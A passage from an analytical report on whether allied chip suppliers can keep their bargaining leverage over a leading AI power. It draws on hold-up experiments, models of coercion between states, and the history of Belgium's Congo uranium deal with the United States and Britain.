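Of the 40 sellers who played without any communication, 14 invested, which is more than the theory predicts. Four buyers made the most common offer, 80 kronor, which repays the seller's 60 and divides the remaining 40 equally. Other buyers offered very little, and sellers rejected the three lowest offers. The sellers who invested lost about 13 kronor on average, though with so few of them the loss could be due to chance.

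Sloof (2008), in *Price-setting power vs. private information*, let 160 participants, mostly economics students in Amsterdam, choose how much to invest. The joint gain to buyer and seller was largest at 50 units. When the buyer set the price, sellers should in theory have invested nothing, but they invested about 30 units on average in the first half of the session and 27 in the second. Each extra unit cost more than the last, so a seller who stopped at 27 still created nearly four-fifths of the largest possible joint gain. When sellers set the price, they invested about 38. In another version, only the seller knew how good its outside option was, which should in theory have encouraged investment but made no clear difference. An ally might therefore gain more from a say over prices than from keeping quiet about its other customers.

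Reciprocity seems to explain some of this investment. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), in *On the relation between asset ownership and specific investments*, found that players saw a partner's high investment as fair and worth rewarding, and that investors anticipated this. But Erlei and Siemer (2014), in *Endogenous Property Rights in a Hold-up Experiment*, repeated the experiment and added a version in which players bid for the assets at auction. They conclude that the original result depended on the experimenter assigning ownership, and that their evidence largely agrees with standard theory. Perhaps people who have paid for a strong position feel entitled to use it, and American firms, which have spent heavily on AI, might feel the same.

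A concern for fairness can even cause hold-up. *Hold-up induced by demand for fairness* describes a game in which purely selfish players would have no hold-up problem, yet participants invested less than half of the time. The proposed explanation is that people demand an equal split, which can leave an investor with too little.

Erlei and Ross list eleven earlier papers on hold-up experiments and write that most of them broadly confirm underinvestment. Goodwill appears to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

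### Promises and threats

Ellingsen and Johannesson also ran two versions of their game with written messages. In one, the seller could send the buyer a message along with the investment decision, and in the other, the buyer could send the seller a message before that decision.

| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer to investors (kronor) | Investors' average profit (kronor) |
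| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 40 | 35% | 48.6 | −12.9 |
| Seller | 33 | 64% | 63.3 | −6.4 |
| Buyer | 30 | 53% | 70.0 | 8.8 |

Seventeen of the 30 buyers promised to offer 70 or 80 kronor. Ten of the sellers who received such a promise invested, and all ten buyers kept their word. The other seven sellers did not invest. This was the only version of the experiment in which investing paid on average. The higher offers are unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in investment from 35% to 53% could be.

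Threats worked less well. Nine of the 21 sellers who invested threatened to reject any offer below the split they suggested. Five of the nine buyers offered less anyway, and four of the five sellers who received these lower offers accepted them, including one who had demanded at least 80 and took 30. Sellers seem to have overrated their threats, since they invested most often when they could send a message but still lost money on average.

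Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by a dislike of inequality. A seller who accepts 50 ends up 10 kronor down while the buyer is 50 up, a gap of 60. Rejecting the offer leaves the same gap, with the seller 60 down and the buyer with nothing, so even a seller who strongly dislikes inequality has little reason to carry out a threat to reject. But a buyer who breaks a promise to split equally gains money by making the outcome less equal. In their model, a dislike of inequality therefore makes the stronger party's promises more credible and the weaker party's threats less credible. If this applies to allied suppliers, they would do better to obtain a promise before investing than to threaten to refuse bad terms afterwards.

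In a second experiment by the same economists, *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), both players named the share they wanted, which made their bargaining power more equal. Without communication, investment was low and the players coordinated poorly. A message from one side helped, and sellers did at least as well when the buyer sent it. Ellingsen and Johannesson also cite David Sally's review of 130 experiments on social dilemmas, which found that communication greatly increased cooperation. Almost all of those experiments involved promises, so they provide little evidence that threats work.

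Retaliation can still matter if the investor controls the product. Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen predicted that the prospect of an angry response would encourage investment only when the investor held control rights over the proceeds. *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior* (Morita and Servátka, 2018) cites their experiment, which supported this prediction. By this reasoning, an ally would be in a stronger position if it could withhold its factory's output than if the leader controlled that output.

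### When one side has a better alternative

A leader that can replace its suppliers has a better outside option, but experiments suggest that a modestly better option may not change the price. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two bargaining rules discussed for the chip example. Under one rule, an alternative matters only if a party would really leave the talks to take it. That rule predicted the results well compared with the other, the even split. This counts against the chip example's formula, except where the leader can use its alternative during the talks.

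The rule that did well implies that the seller should invest efficiently when the buyer's alternative is good enough to make leaving attractive. The seller then only has to match that alternative, and keeps all of any further gain from its investment. Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) tested this in *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* and found that investment still fell short of the efficient level in this case. When the buyer's alternative was too weak to matter, hold-up was milder than predicted.

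Fairness also gives some protection to a seller that loses its outside offer. In Sloof's experiment, buyers who had invested and set the price proposed about 4,500 points to sellers with an outside offer of 4,000, and about 2,000 to sellers with none. Losing the outside offer therefore reduced the proposal by about 2,500 points, rather than the full 4,000. An ally that gives up its Chinese customers might hope for similar generosity, but it would still be worse off.

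Morita and Servátka studied what happens when a player pays for an alternative purely to bargain better, much as a leading AI power might build a standby factory. They recruited 202 students in New Zealand. In each pair, one player proposed how to divide 100 tokens and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. Before receiving it, the second player could spend 10 tokens on a fallback that paid out only if they rejected the proposal. Proposers made one offer for a partner who had bought the fallback and another for one who had not.

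| Value of the fallback (tokens) | Players who bought it | Average offer if bought | Average offer if not bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 44% | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| 35 | 57% | 43.9 | 38.1 |
| 65 | 84% | 56.2 | 45.1 |

The two smaller fallbacks raised the average offer by less than the 10 tokens they cost. The largest, worth 65 tokens, raised it by 11, and its owner could also reject a poor offer and take the 65. Nine of the 27 players who bought it rejected their offers, which left their partners with nothing. In a follow-up experiment, Morita and Servátka compared fallbacks that players chose with fallbacks that a computer assigned at random. The comparison suggests proposers resented the purchase only when the fallback was worth 65.

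A standby factory that replaces a small part of an ally's output might therefore gain the leader little and cause little offence, while one that replaces most of it could end the cooperation. The player with the fallback only responded to terms here, but the leader may be the one proposing them. Morita and Servátka mention an experiment by Eckel and Gilles in which the proposer had the fallback, and proposers kept more as it improved.

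*Does Group Identity Prevent Inefficient Investment in Outside Option?* reports an experiment in which a shared group identity did not reduce spending on outside options, although it had eased the underinvestment problem in earlier work by the same researchers. If alliances work the same way, an ally may feel safe enough to build a plant for a leader that is no less inclined to duplicate it.

### Contracts, fees and shared ownership

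Formal terms can raise investment more than goodwill does, if they reward the right decision. In *Contracts and Capacity Investment in Supply Chains*, Davis and Leider (2018) had 228 participants play retailers and suppliers over ten rounds. In each round, a pair bargained for up to four minutes, and the supplier could then spend 35 to expand its capacity from 10 units to 20. Demand was equally likely to be 10 or 20 units, and the retailer received 10 for each unit sold. Expansion therefore added five sales on average, worth 50 to the pair, but the supplier could expect to recover its 35 only if the retailer paid it at least 7 per unit.

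When pairs of suppliers and retailers could bargain only over price, they agreed on an average price of 5.61, and suppliers invested 35% of the time. The rate rose to 52% when the retailer also committed to buying a minimum quantity, and to 71% when it promised a bonus for meeting all demand. It reached 87% when the retailer paid a fee that the supplier forfeited if it did not expand. The fee worked best, probably because it depended directly on the investment.

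The fee lowered the retailers' expected profit to 43, from 51 when the pairs bargained only over price, and raised the suppliers' from 54 to 70. Davis and Leider found that bargainers focused more on the price than on the fee. The fee averaged about 28, although about 9 would have been enough to make investment worthwhile at the agreed prices. Government negotiators would probably be more careful, so an ally should not count on such a generous fee.

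Participants in this experiment could not renegotiate, which removes much of the danger of hold-up. Hoppe and Schmitz allowed renegotiation in their experiment on option contracts and cooperative investment, which had 960 participants, and the contracts still increased investment significantly. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that contracts may serve as reference points, an idea from Hart and Moore that people judge later treatment by what they first agreed. This is a reason for allies to ask for exact figures even when they doubt that they could enforce them. But the contracts in the experiment were binding within the game, whereas the Pax Silica Declaration has no legal force.

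Sharing ownership may help too. In *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights*, Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt (2008) studied pairs in which each player could invest between 1 and 10 units. Each unit cost the investor 12 and added 22 to the pair's income. If one player was the sole owner and paid the other a fixed wage, a selfish owner would invest 10 units and a selfish employee 1, for a joint gain of 110. Under joint ownership, each player would get back only 11 of every 12 spent, so selfish players would both invest the minimum, for a joint gain of 20.

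Fehr and colleagues ran eight sessions in Munich with 20 to 24 students each and found the reverse. Joint ownership was the most efficient, and most pairs chose it even when one player started as sole owner. A joint owner who invests one more unit loses only 1 and gives the partner 11, so a little trust is enough to start an exchange of favours. For an allied supplier, the closest equivalent to joint ownership would be a share in the profits from American AI, which would make it less dependent on the price of its chips or machines.

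### From students to governments

Participants in these experiments earned small sums, about $26 on average in Davis and Leider's. Ellingsen and Johannesson estimated that their participants' discomfort at breaking a promise was equivalent to losing about 24 kronor, or roughly $3, with a plausible range from 4 to 44 kronor. They ask whether this amount is fixed or grows with the amount at stake. If it is fixed, it would be negligible to a government with billions of dollars to gain.

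The buyers in the lab also made promises that came due within the same session, and they had no alternative partner who might become more attractive in the meantime. An allied supplier has to worry about a promise that comes due years later, when AI may have replaced what it sells, so the ten kept promises are weak evidence that a buyer would keep that kind of promise.

The government that made a promise may have left office by the time it is tested. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate two motives for keeping a promise: not wanting to disappoint the other person, and wanting to keep one's word for its own sake. The other person's expectations could not account for the results, which suggests that people value keeping their word. A new president who never made the promise might therefore not feel bound by it, however much the ally was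 relying on it. Even the official who did make it acts for an organisation, and Morita and Servátka accept that the effects they study may be weaker when managers act for their firms.

Governments also have a motive to protect their reputations, which most of these students lacked because their games were anonymous. Haruvy, Katok and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship-specific investment and hold-up problems in supply chains*, found that reputation increased investment. Unlike a personal dislike of lying, however, concern for reputation would weaken if the leading AI power expected to need fewer partners.

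## Models of bargaining and dependence between states

Courts usually cannot enforce agreements between governments, so these agreements last only while each side has some other reason to keep them. States also deal with each other on many subjects at once, which lets the stronger one demand concessions beyond a lower price, such as a military base, a diplomatic vote or a ban on sales to a third country.

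Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, describes a political hold-up problem, in which a state passes up a productive investment because it fears the investment would help another state extract political concessions. In the running example, when the leader has no alternative, the supplier sinks 40, receives 50 and makes a profit of 10. Suppose the leader threatens, once the plant is finished, to stop buying unless the ally's government makes a foreign-policy concession that costs it 15. The government gives in, because refusing would cost its economy 50. But the country would have been better off without the plant, and a government that foresaw the demand would have discouraged the firm from building it. A guaranteed price would not have helped, because the leader never tried to change the price.

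Carnegie built a formal model of this argument and tested it with data on the World Trade Organization (WTO), which helps enforce trade agreements and so discourages members from using trade as a threat against each other. If fear of political demands was holding trade back, WTO membership should have helped most where that fear was greatest. She found that the WTO increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, meaning states that differ in capabilities, type of government or alliances. Membership also increased investment in fixed capital and trade in contract-intensive goods, which often require specific investments by the buyer or seller. Tariff cuts alone would not obviously produce this pattern, but a general improvement in relations might, if states tend to join the WTO when they are already starting to trust each other.

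The four suppliers are democracies allied with the United States, but they are much weaker than it is. Carnegie's findings suggest that they would gain less from a binding institution than America's rivals would, though they would gain more if AI widened the gap in capabilities. The WTO offers them little protection because its rules contain a national-security exception, which governments usually invoke to justify chip export controls. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (2015), Carnegie argues that trade institutions displace coercion into other policy areas. If a new treaty limited only export controls, an ally might face the same demand backed by a threat to raise tariffs or withdraw troops.

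### Rights that an agreement leaves open

Cooley and Spruyt, in *Contracting States*, apply the theory of incomplete contracts to agreements in which states share or give up part of their sovereign powers. Spruyt explains in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009) that much depends on who holds the residual rights of control. Suppose one state lets another exploit its oil and also grants it the residual rights over the land. If the land later proves useful as an airfield, the second state benefits, although nobody mentioned an airfield in the agreement.

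Spruyt expects the holder of the residual rights to bargain hard in any renegotiation, and to do better than its overall strength would suggest. American military bases are his main example. The host usually keeps the residual rights, and much weaker states have bargained successfully with Washington over bases on their soil. A rival partner strengthens the host further. Uzbekistan expelled the United States from a base in July 2005, after Russia had signalled that it would interfere less in the country's internal affairs.

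A Dutch or Taiwanese factory resembles such a base, since the host government can regulate it in ways no agreement foresaw. When TSMC builds in Arizona instead of Taiwan, it still owns the plant, but the United States gains the host government's control over it. Frontier AI access would reverse the roles in a base agreement, because the ally would receive a right to use the models while the leader kept the power to decide everything else. The comparison with Uzbekistan overstates the allies' bargaining power, since they cannot easily offer their chips or machines to China.

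According to Spruyt, whoever holds the residual rights bears most of the burden of making a credible commitment. He expects small states to avoid incomplete contracts with powerful ones unless the powerful states bind themselves and transfer those rights to a third party. The Pax Silica Declaration does not transfer them. The leader would have reason to resist doing so, because third parties tend to extend their powers. Spruyt cites the European Parliament, which interpreted its rules in ways that gave it more influence than many member states had intended.

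### When power shifts faster than payment can compensate

War is costly, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains one way they can still fail to settle, even when each knows everything about the other. In his model, two parties divide a stream of benefits, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can use force to lock in a share of the whole stream, but this destroys part of it. The amount each can lock in changes over time.

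Suppose party 1 is growing stronger. It would like to buy off party 2 with a promise of future payments, but party 2 knows that party 1 will later refuse to accept less than it could then take by force. Powell shows that conflict follows if

δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

Here *B* is the value of the whole stream, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the amounts the two parties can lock in, *t* is the current period, and δ is the weight the parties give to the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how fast power is shifting to party 1. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value the parties save by avoiding conflict. They fail to agree when the shift in a single period is larger than this surplus.

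The same logic can apply to chips. Suppose a leader and an allied supplier together produce 100 in each of two periods and value both periods equally. By the second period, AI will let the leader produce 80 alone, so the leader will then leave the ally no more than 20. Even if the leader hands over the entire 100 in the first period, the ally can count on only 120. The ally could instead stop deliveries in the first period until it received something the leader could not take back, such as shares in American AI companies. Suppose the stoppage would waste 30 of the total 200, and the ally would end up with 130 and the leader with 40. The ally then does better by stopping deliveries.

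Both sides would prefer to avoid the stoppage and split the 200 into 135 for the ally and 65 for the leader. But the leader would then have to give the ally 35 in the second period, and it cannot credibly promise more than 20. In Powell's terms, the amount the leader can secure rises by 40, from 40 to 80, which is more than the 30 saved by avoiding the stoppage. If AI progressed more slowly and the leader could produce only 60 alone in the second period, it could credibly promise up to 40, and the two sides could agree.

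Real allies probably cannot secure anything like 130, because a supplier that stops deliveries loses income and may gain nothing lasting, whereas a state that conquers territory can keep it. Suppose the ally in the example could secure only 60. The leader could then satisfy it with 40 in the first period and 20 in the second. Bargaining would not break down and nothing would be wasted, but the ally's income would halve. Powell's condition identifies when bargaining fails, but an ally can lose most of its share even when bargaining succeeds.

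Powell also considers disputes over things that are sources of power, such as high ground. A state that gives up a little territory is weaker in the next negotiation and may have to give up more. He discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which this never leads to war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. The weakening state keeps conceding because each time it is indifferent between resisting and conceding. In Powell's version, if war destroys 20% of what is at stake, war is certain only if a concession would raise the rival's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points. Similarly, an ally that moves its production to the United States one factory at a time could give up most of its leverage without any one request being worth a serious dispute.

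The leader may also want to end its dependence on an ally that has never threatened it. Powell notes that a state may attack an enemy because deterring it forever would cost more than removing the threat. He quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war. The leader could apply the same reasoning to chips peacefully, by replacing its ally's supplies. If protecting supplies from Taiwan costs the leader 10 a year, spending 60 to replace them pays off after six years, however reliable Taiwan has been.

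*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) adds the option of stopping the shift. In its two-period model, humans can halt the transition to more independent AI after the first period and keep the current agreement. They do so if they expect the second agreement to give them less. Halting may leave both sides worse off, and a credible promise made in the first period would prevent that loss. Mohseni notes that such a promise is itself the result of bargaining, so the weaker party should seek it while it still has leverage.

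This advice also applies to allied suppliers, but they mostly lack the power to halt. ASML could slow the construction of new factories by withholding machines, but chips already in American data centres would keep running and could help to design replacements. A single memory maker could do even less.

Mohseni also finds that a stronger party that doesn't care about the weaker one will pay at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without the weaker party's help. A leader that could produce 70% as much alone would pay no more than 30% of its output, however productive it becomes. American self-sufficiency therefore threatens the allies' share, but American growth in itself does not. In another of Mohseni's results, if several identical suppliers can each provide the input, competition leaves each with only what it would get without a deal. SK Hynix and Samsung face some of this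 danger. A shortage protects them for now, since neither can serve the whole market, but that protection would end if the memory industry overbuilt.

### Joined threats and the value of restraint

The models above treat one relationship at a time. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, trace a dominant state's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. Suppose an ally gains 30 from selling chips to the leader and 20 from using American cloud services. It would refuse a demand costing 40 if it risked losing only one of these, but comply if it risked losing both. An ally that compares only the value of its chips and of access to AI could therefore misjudge its position, because the leader can also threaten its access to other markets.

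In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), the same economists examine how other countries defend themselves. In their model, every government first sets policies for its own firms. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which they must pay it or change what they buy to keep access to its inputs. A firm agrees if complying costs less than losing access. The hegemon's power is the gap between what the firm earns with access and what it earns without.

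The hegemon can widen the gap between what foreign firms earn with and without access to its product by improving the product or by making the alternatives worse. It pushes foreign firms to rely on its product more than would be best for the world. The foreign country keeps only what its firms would earn without access, so it wants to improve its alternatives. Clayton and colleagues use payment systems as their main example because these become more useful as more people join them. A country that joins the American system leaves its own system with fewer users, which makes that system a weaker alternative.

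Under these assumptions, each country's best policy is to subsidise its own system and ban the American one. All countries end up worse off than if the hegemon had lacked the power to coerce. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark. In their more general model, countries only tend in this direction. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) offers a milder defence. In its model, a country can deter coercion by setting a strategic supply target, and the best target restricts trade as little as possible.

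The hegemon can avoid much of this loss by limiting its own coercion. Suppose an ally would gain 20 by building its industries around American AI instead of a weaker system of its own. If it expects the hegemon to take all 20 later, it has no reason to join, and the hegemon gets nothing. If the hegemon can commit to taking no more than 12, the ally joins and keeps 8, and the hegemon gets 12. Clayton and colleagues interpret multilateral institutions as a way for a hegemon to make such commitments and so preserve its power by attracting participants.

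Allies can therefore argue that the leader would profit from binding itself, which is a better argument than an appeal to fairness. But it works only while the allies can still threaten to stay out, so it is probably stronger for AI services, which most countries are still deciding how to adopt, than for existing chip plants.

### How leverage falls as substitutes appear

A dominant supplier can lose much of its leverage by losing a small share of the market. Clayton and colleagues emphasise that controlling 95% of an input gives much more power than controlling 85%, because the extra 10% available from other suppliers is a workable alternative for a medium-sized economy. They estimate power from how much each sector spends on the hegemon's inputs and how easily buyers can switch. They find that the coalition aligned with the United States often controls more than 80 or 90% of the global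 financial services that other countries use.

Standard algebra for the type of production function they use shows how steep the effect can be. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of 3, meaning that buyers reduce their relative use of a source by about 3% when its relative price rises by 1%.

| Share of the input that a supplier controls | Cost of the input after a cut-off, as a multiple of the original cost |
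| --- | --- |
| 95% | 4.5 |
| 85% | 2.6 |
| 70% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.4 |

If the supplier's share falls from 95% to 85%, the extra cost it can impose falls by more than half. If switching is harder, with an elasticity of 1.5, the cost multiples rise to 400 at a 95% share and 44 at an 85% share. Production would effectively stop in both cases, so losing those 10 percentage points would hardly weaken the supplier.

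Clayton and colleagues present this pattern as encouraging for countries facing a hegemon, since a little diversification makes them much more secure. The same pattern can also work against allied chip suppliers. The leader might escape most of ASML's leverage with a modest second source, without replacing ASML, provided that the second source could expand quickly in a crisis.

That condition is hard to meet for chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), chokepoint power depends not only on market share but also on switching costs, the time needed to qualify a new supplier, inventories and the time needed to build capacity. The table leaves out these other factors and assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet all demand at their old prices. A factory that makes 15% of the leader's chips cannot suddenly make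 the rest, so an ally could keep considerable short-term leverage even after losing most of its long-term leverage.

### Where the models fit chips badly

Models of coercion usually allow only one side to make threats. In Clayton and colleagues' model, only the hegemon can coerce, and each firm it threatens is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by cutting it off. This assumption fits ASML and TSMC poorly, because the American AI industry would suffer badly if Washington stopped either from operating. The model therefore overstates the leader's power over these firms today, though it would become more accurate if the leader replaced them.

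Overall trade figures have the same weakness. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates how much economic activity each country would lose if trade with a partner stopped. Belarus would lose more than a tenth if it stopped trading with Russia, as would Vietnam if it stopped trading with China, while Russia and China would each lose 0.6% or less. Size explains most of this inequality, but when neither economy is more than twice as large as the other, the smaller one is in the stronger position in nearly a quarter of pairs. The American economy is more than 20 times as large as the Dutch one, so this kind of measure would make the Netherlands look almost powerless against the United States.

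Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an upstream input is such a small part of the final cost that even a large price rise barely affects the finished product. The danger to the buyer is losing the input altogether. Akimitsu compares the stages of AI production on an index that reaches 10,000 when one firm controls a market. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, against about 1,150 for the use of frontier models. Because the index counts firms, the low score for models can understate allies' dependence on the United States, whose government can restrict every American firm at once.

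Private ownership complicates bargaining for the allies too. ASML and TSMC answer to shareholders, who may care more about American subsidies or sales than about the long-term leverage of the firms' home countries. In a paper for the centenary of Chile's central bank, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare threats against firms with threats against governments. A hegemon may prefer to pressure a government when that government can influence firms that the hegemon cannot easily coerce directly. This may help explain why the US government has lobbied the Dutch government over ASML's exports as well as using its own rules. An allied government needs similar influence over its firms if it wants to use their market position in bargaining.

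Politics inside the leading state also matters. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose a costly conflict if it improves the faction's chances of staying in power, even though a settlement would be better for the country. An American administration might likewise prefer a public dispute with an ally to a quiet agreement that would benefit both economies.

Military protection may be the most important thing the economic models leave out. Japan and South Korea rely on American security guarantees, while Taiwan relies on American arms and the possibility of American help. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a study of US chip controls, draws on a theory of unequal alliances to argue that a stronger ally can use rewards and punishments to secure cooperation, but that too much inequality can trap weaker allies in policies against their interests. The leader could tie protection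 to chip policy, just as it links threats across markets.

Protection also gives the leader a reason to treat its allies well. In Mohseni's model, a party that no longer needs its partner keeps the partner better off only if it cares about the partner's welfare. A leader competing with China has a practical reason to care, because prosperous allies are more useful in a conflict. But part of the American interest in defending Taiwan comes from its chip factories. While the United States needs them, it can hardly threaten to leave Taiwan undefended. If AI reduced that need, the threat would become more credible and Taiwan's chips would give it less leverage.

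## Historical cases of allies that supplied a scarce input

The United States has relied on allies for scarce inputs before, and sometimes promised to deliver part of their reward later. Belgium sold it uranium from the Congo, starting in the Second World War. Japanese firms made most of the world's memory chips in the late 1980s. Turkish firms made parts for the American-led F-35 fighter programme. Intelsat, which set up the first worldwide satellite telephone network, depended on American allies for money and for the telephone systems at the other end of each call.

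| Case | Ally's contribution | Leader's promise | Fall in the leader's need | Outcome for the ally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium, from 1944 | Congo uranium, with first refusal on later output | A share in commercial atomic energy | Gradual, over the 1950s | More revenue from 1951, reactor technology from 1955 |
| Japan, from 1986 | Most of the world's memory chips | An end to American dumping cases | About a decade, as Korean firms grew | High prices for a time, tariffs in 1987, later loss of the market |
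| Turkey, from 2002 | Money and about 1,000 parts | Jets and factory orders | About three years | Orders until about 2022, no jets |
| Intelsat members, from 1964 | Money, ground stations and telephone traffic | New terms after an interim period | None while the system grew | A permanent agreement in 1973 that cut American voting power |

Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule. Arrangements that end in a quarrel leave more records than quiet ones, so a search for examples will tend to find quarrels. None of the four involved the main danger that suppliers face from advanced AI, which is that a new technology suddenly makes their contribution worthless. The cases are more useful for showing how deferred promises worked in practice and what allies did when they were dissatisfied.

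### Belgium's uranium

In 1944 the richest known uranium ore was in the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. On 26 September, Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the American ambassador in London the agreed terms for its sale (Spaak 1944, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*). Belgium guaranteed delivery of ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, and gave the United States and Britain first refusal on all Congo uranium until that order was complete and for ten years afterwards. The buyers agreed to help the mining company get the materials it needed to reopen the mine.

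Under Clause 9, if the two buyers decided to use the ore as a commercial source of energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". Belgium could not use the ore for energy without their agreement, and could keep only reasonable quantities for scientific research and non-energy industrial purposes. Belgium had therefore given the buyers first call on its ore and a veto over its own atomic power in return for a promise with no date or quantity. The clause was still firmer than the access offer in the Pax Silica Declaration, because it named the governments that owed the benefit and its "will admit" is a stronger commitment than the Declaration's "will endeavor".

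By May 1947 Spaak wanted to know how the buyers would honour the clause. In a memorandum that the American ambassador cabled home, Spaak called the clause "of paramount importance for Belgium" and asked for a specific interpretation as soon as possible (Kirk (1947), *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*). He also wanted to publish the agreement, arguing that secrecy made people imagine something worse. According to a U.S. State Department record, the ambassador gave the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, the names of the few senior Belgian officials who knew of the accords. He added that it was already rather widely known that most of the Congo's ore went to the United States and Britain.

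The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the promise harder to keep because it barred officials from giving other countries information on industrial uses of atomic energy. Congress passed it while the Belgian agreement was still secret. Belgium could not take the matter to court. In 1949 its new foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, and its ambassador insisted to American officials that the arrangement was an agreement, though not a treaty, according to another U.S. State Department record.

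Pressure from the Belgian parliament then gave the government a reason to insist. In March 1951 Senator Kluyskens questioned van Zeeland about uranium, and many members supported him. Van Zeeland told the American ambassador that he had given an evasive reply but could not keep the country in uncertainty indefinitely (Murphy (1951), *The Ambassador in Belgium (Murphy) to the Secretary of State*).

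In the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*, the buyers argued in reply that clause 9(a) could not take effect for some time, probably longer than the signatories had anticipated, because commercial atomic power did not yet exist. In the meantime, they offered technical help and $8 million over four years towards a Belgian atomic programme.

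The buyers also argued that Belgium was already doing well. The basic price had risen from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, and would reach $3.90 in mid-1951. The buyers had provided, or were about to provide, $13 million to develop the mine and its surroundings. American atomic weapons protected Belgium, at a cost of many billions of dollars to American taxpayers. Because uranium had no world market, the buyers thought the only way to set a price was to start from the cost of production.

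The Belgian government disagreed about the price. In its reply of 1 June, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, it argued that production cost was a fair basis for pricing only goods that were easy to replace or practically unlimited, whereas the Congo's deposits might be exhausted by the end of the existing contracts. The mining company calculated that the buyers were paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for ore from Colorado, so even an extra tax of 200 francs a kilogram would leave Congo ore cheaper. At about 50 francs to the dollar, that tax would have raised some $36 million on 20 million pounds, the buyers' rough estimate of four years' output, compared with the $8 million they had offered.

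This was an argument about how to divide the gain from trade. The buyers wanted to pay the supplier's costs plus a normal profit, while the Belgians wanted a price that reflected how much worse the buyers' alternative was. Belgium had granted the buyers first refusal, so it could hardly threaten to sell elsewhere. But the colonial government could still tax exports, and the 1944 agreement had not settled the level of that tax. The power to set it was a residual control right, like those host governments have over foreign military bases.

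Some American officials found the tax convenient. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, did not want to agree to it formally. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951), he thought Congress would provide the money more readily if he could present the tax as a fait accompli. On 12 July his commission approved a memorandum of understanding, recorded in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 578* (1951). The memorandum would give the Congo more revenue from its uranium and Belgium technical assistance.

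The Belgian negotiator, Pierre Ryckmans, told the June meeting that the extra tax would go to the Congo, which could then pay for atomic research in Belgium. Sir Christopher Steel, representing Britain, did not see how such research would help the Congo. His objection was reasonable, although Britain also had an interest in paying less. The people of the Congo were not represented at the talks, and the most valuable part of the deferred reward, reactor technology, went mainly to Belgium.

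Belgium got much of that technology in 1955, after Congress relaxed the ban on sharing information. It signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States on 15 June (U.S. State Department, *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses, agreement between United States and Belgium*, 1955) and another with Britain on 18 November (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy*, 1955). Britain agreed to supply reactor designs and fuel, and to let Belgian staff work on the two reactors it was building at Calder Hall. The joint US-British purchasing agency would have a first option on 90% of the Congo's ore in 1956 and 1957, and on 75% from 1958 to 1960, which left Belgium free to use or sell a growing share.

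The British agreement also gave Belgium some insurance. If Belgian ore production fell by 80% from the 1955 level, Belgium could buy back as much uranium as Britain had obtained from it under the agreement. But this right applied only if Britain and the United States had demilitarised their stockpiles or fully covered their civilian needs, and Britain and Belgium would still have to agree on the terms. Britain could also withhold any information that it considered primarily military. Belgium's "equitable" participation had become a right to receive information and make purchases, without a share in the profits of British or American atomic power.

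It is hard to tell how much of this came from the promise of 1944, because after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 the United States offered civil nuclear cooperation to many countries that had sold it no uranium. Belgium did get slightly better terms, since its American agreement allowed it 8 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 90%, for testing materials, while Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands could have 6. American officials apparently wanted to show that Belgium had a preferred position. In 1962 Belgium also commissioned an American-made reactor, BR3, the first of its type in Europe (World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Belgium*).

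Judged by the wording of the 1944 promise, the buyers kept it roughly on time, since Calder Hall did not begin supplying electricity until 1956. Belgium also bargained while the buyers still needed its uranium. In 1952 the Congo supplied about three-fifths of the uranium concentrate available to the United States, Britain and Canada. In the year to June 1958, the United States got three-quarters of its supply from its own mines and Canada's. Belgium lost control of the remaining ore when the Congo became independent in 1960.

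The technology was worth less than Belgium had hoped, because Belgian firms could not compete with large foreign groups once reactors became a commercial product. In 1968 the science minister, Théo Lefèvre, doubted that the country would have spent so much on nuclear research had it known it would be unable to export. Belgium would have had this problem even if the buyers had kept every promise. An ally that gets access to frontier AI might similarly lack the firms to make much money from it.

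### Japan's memory chips

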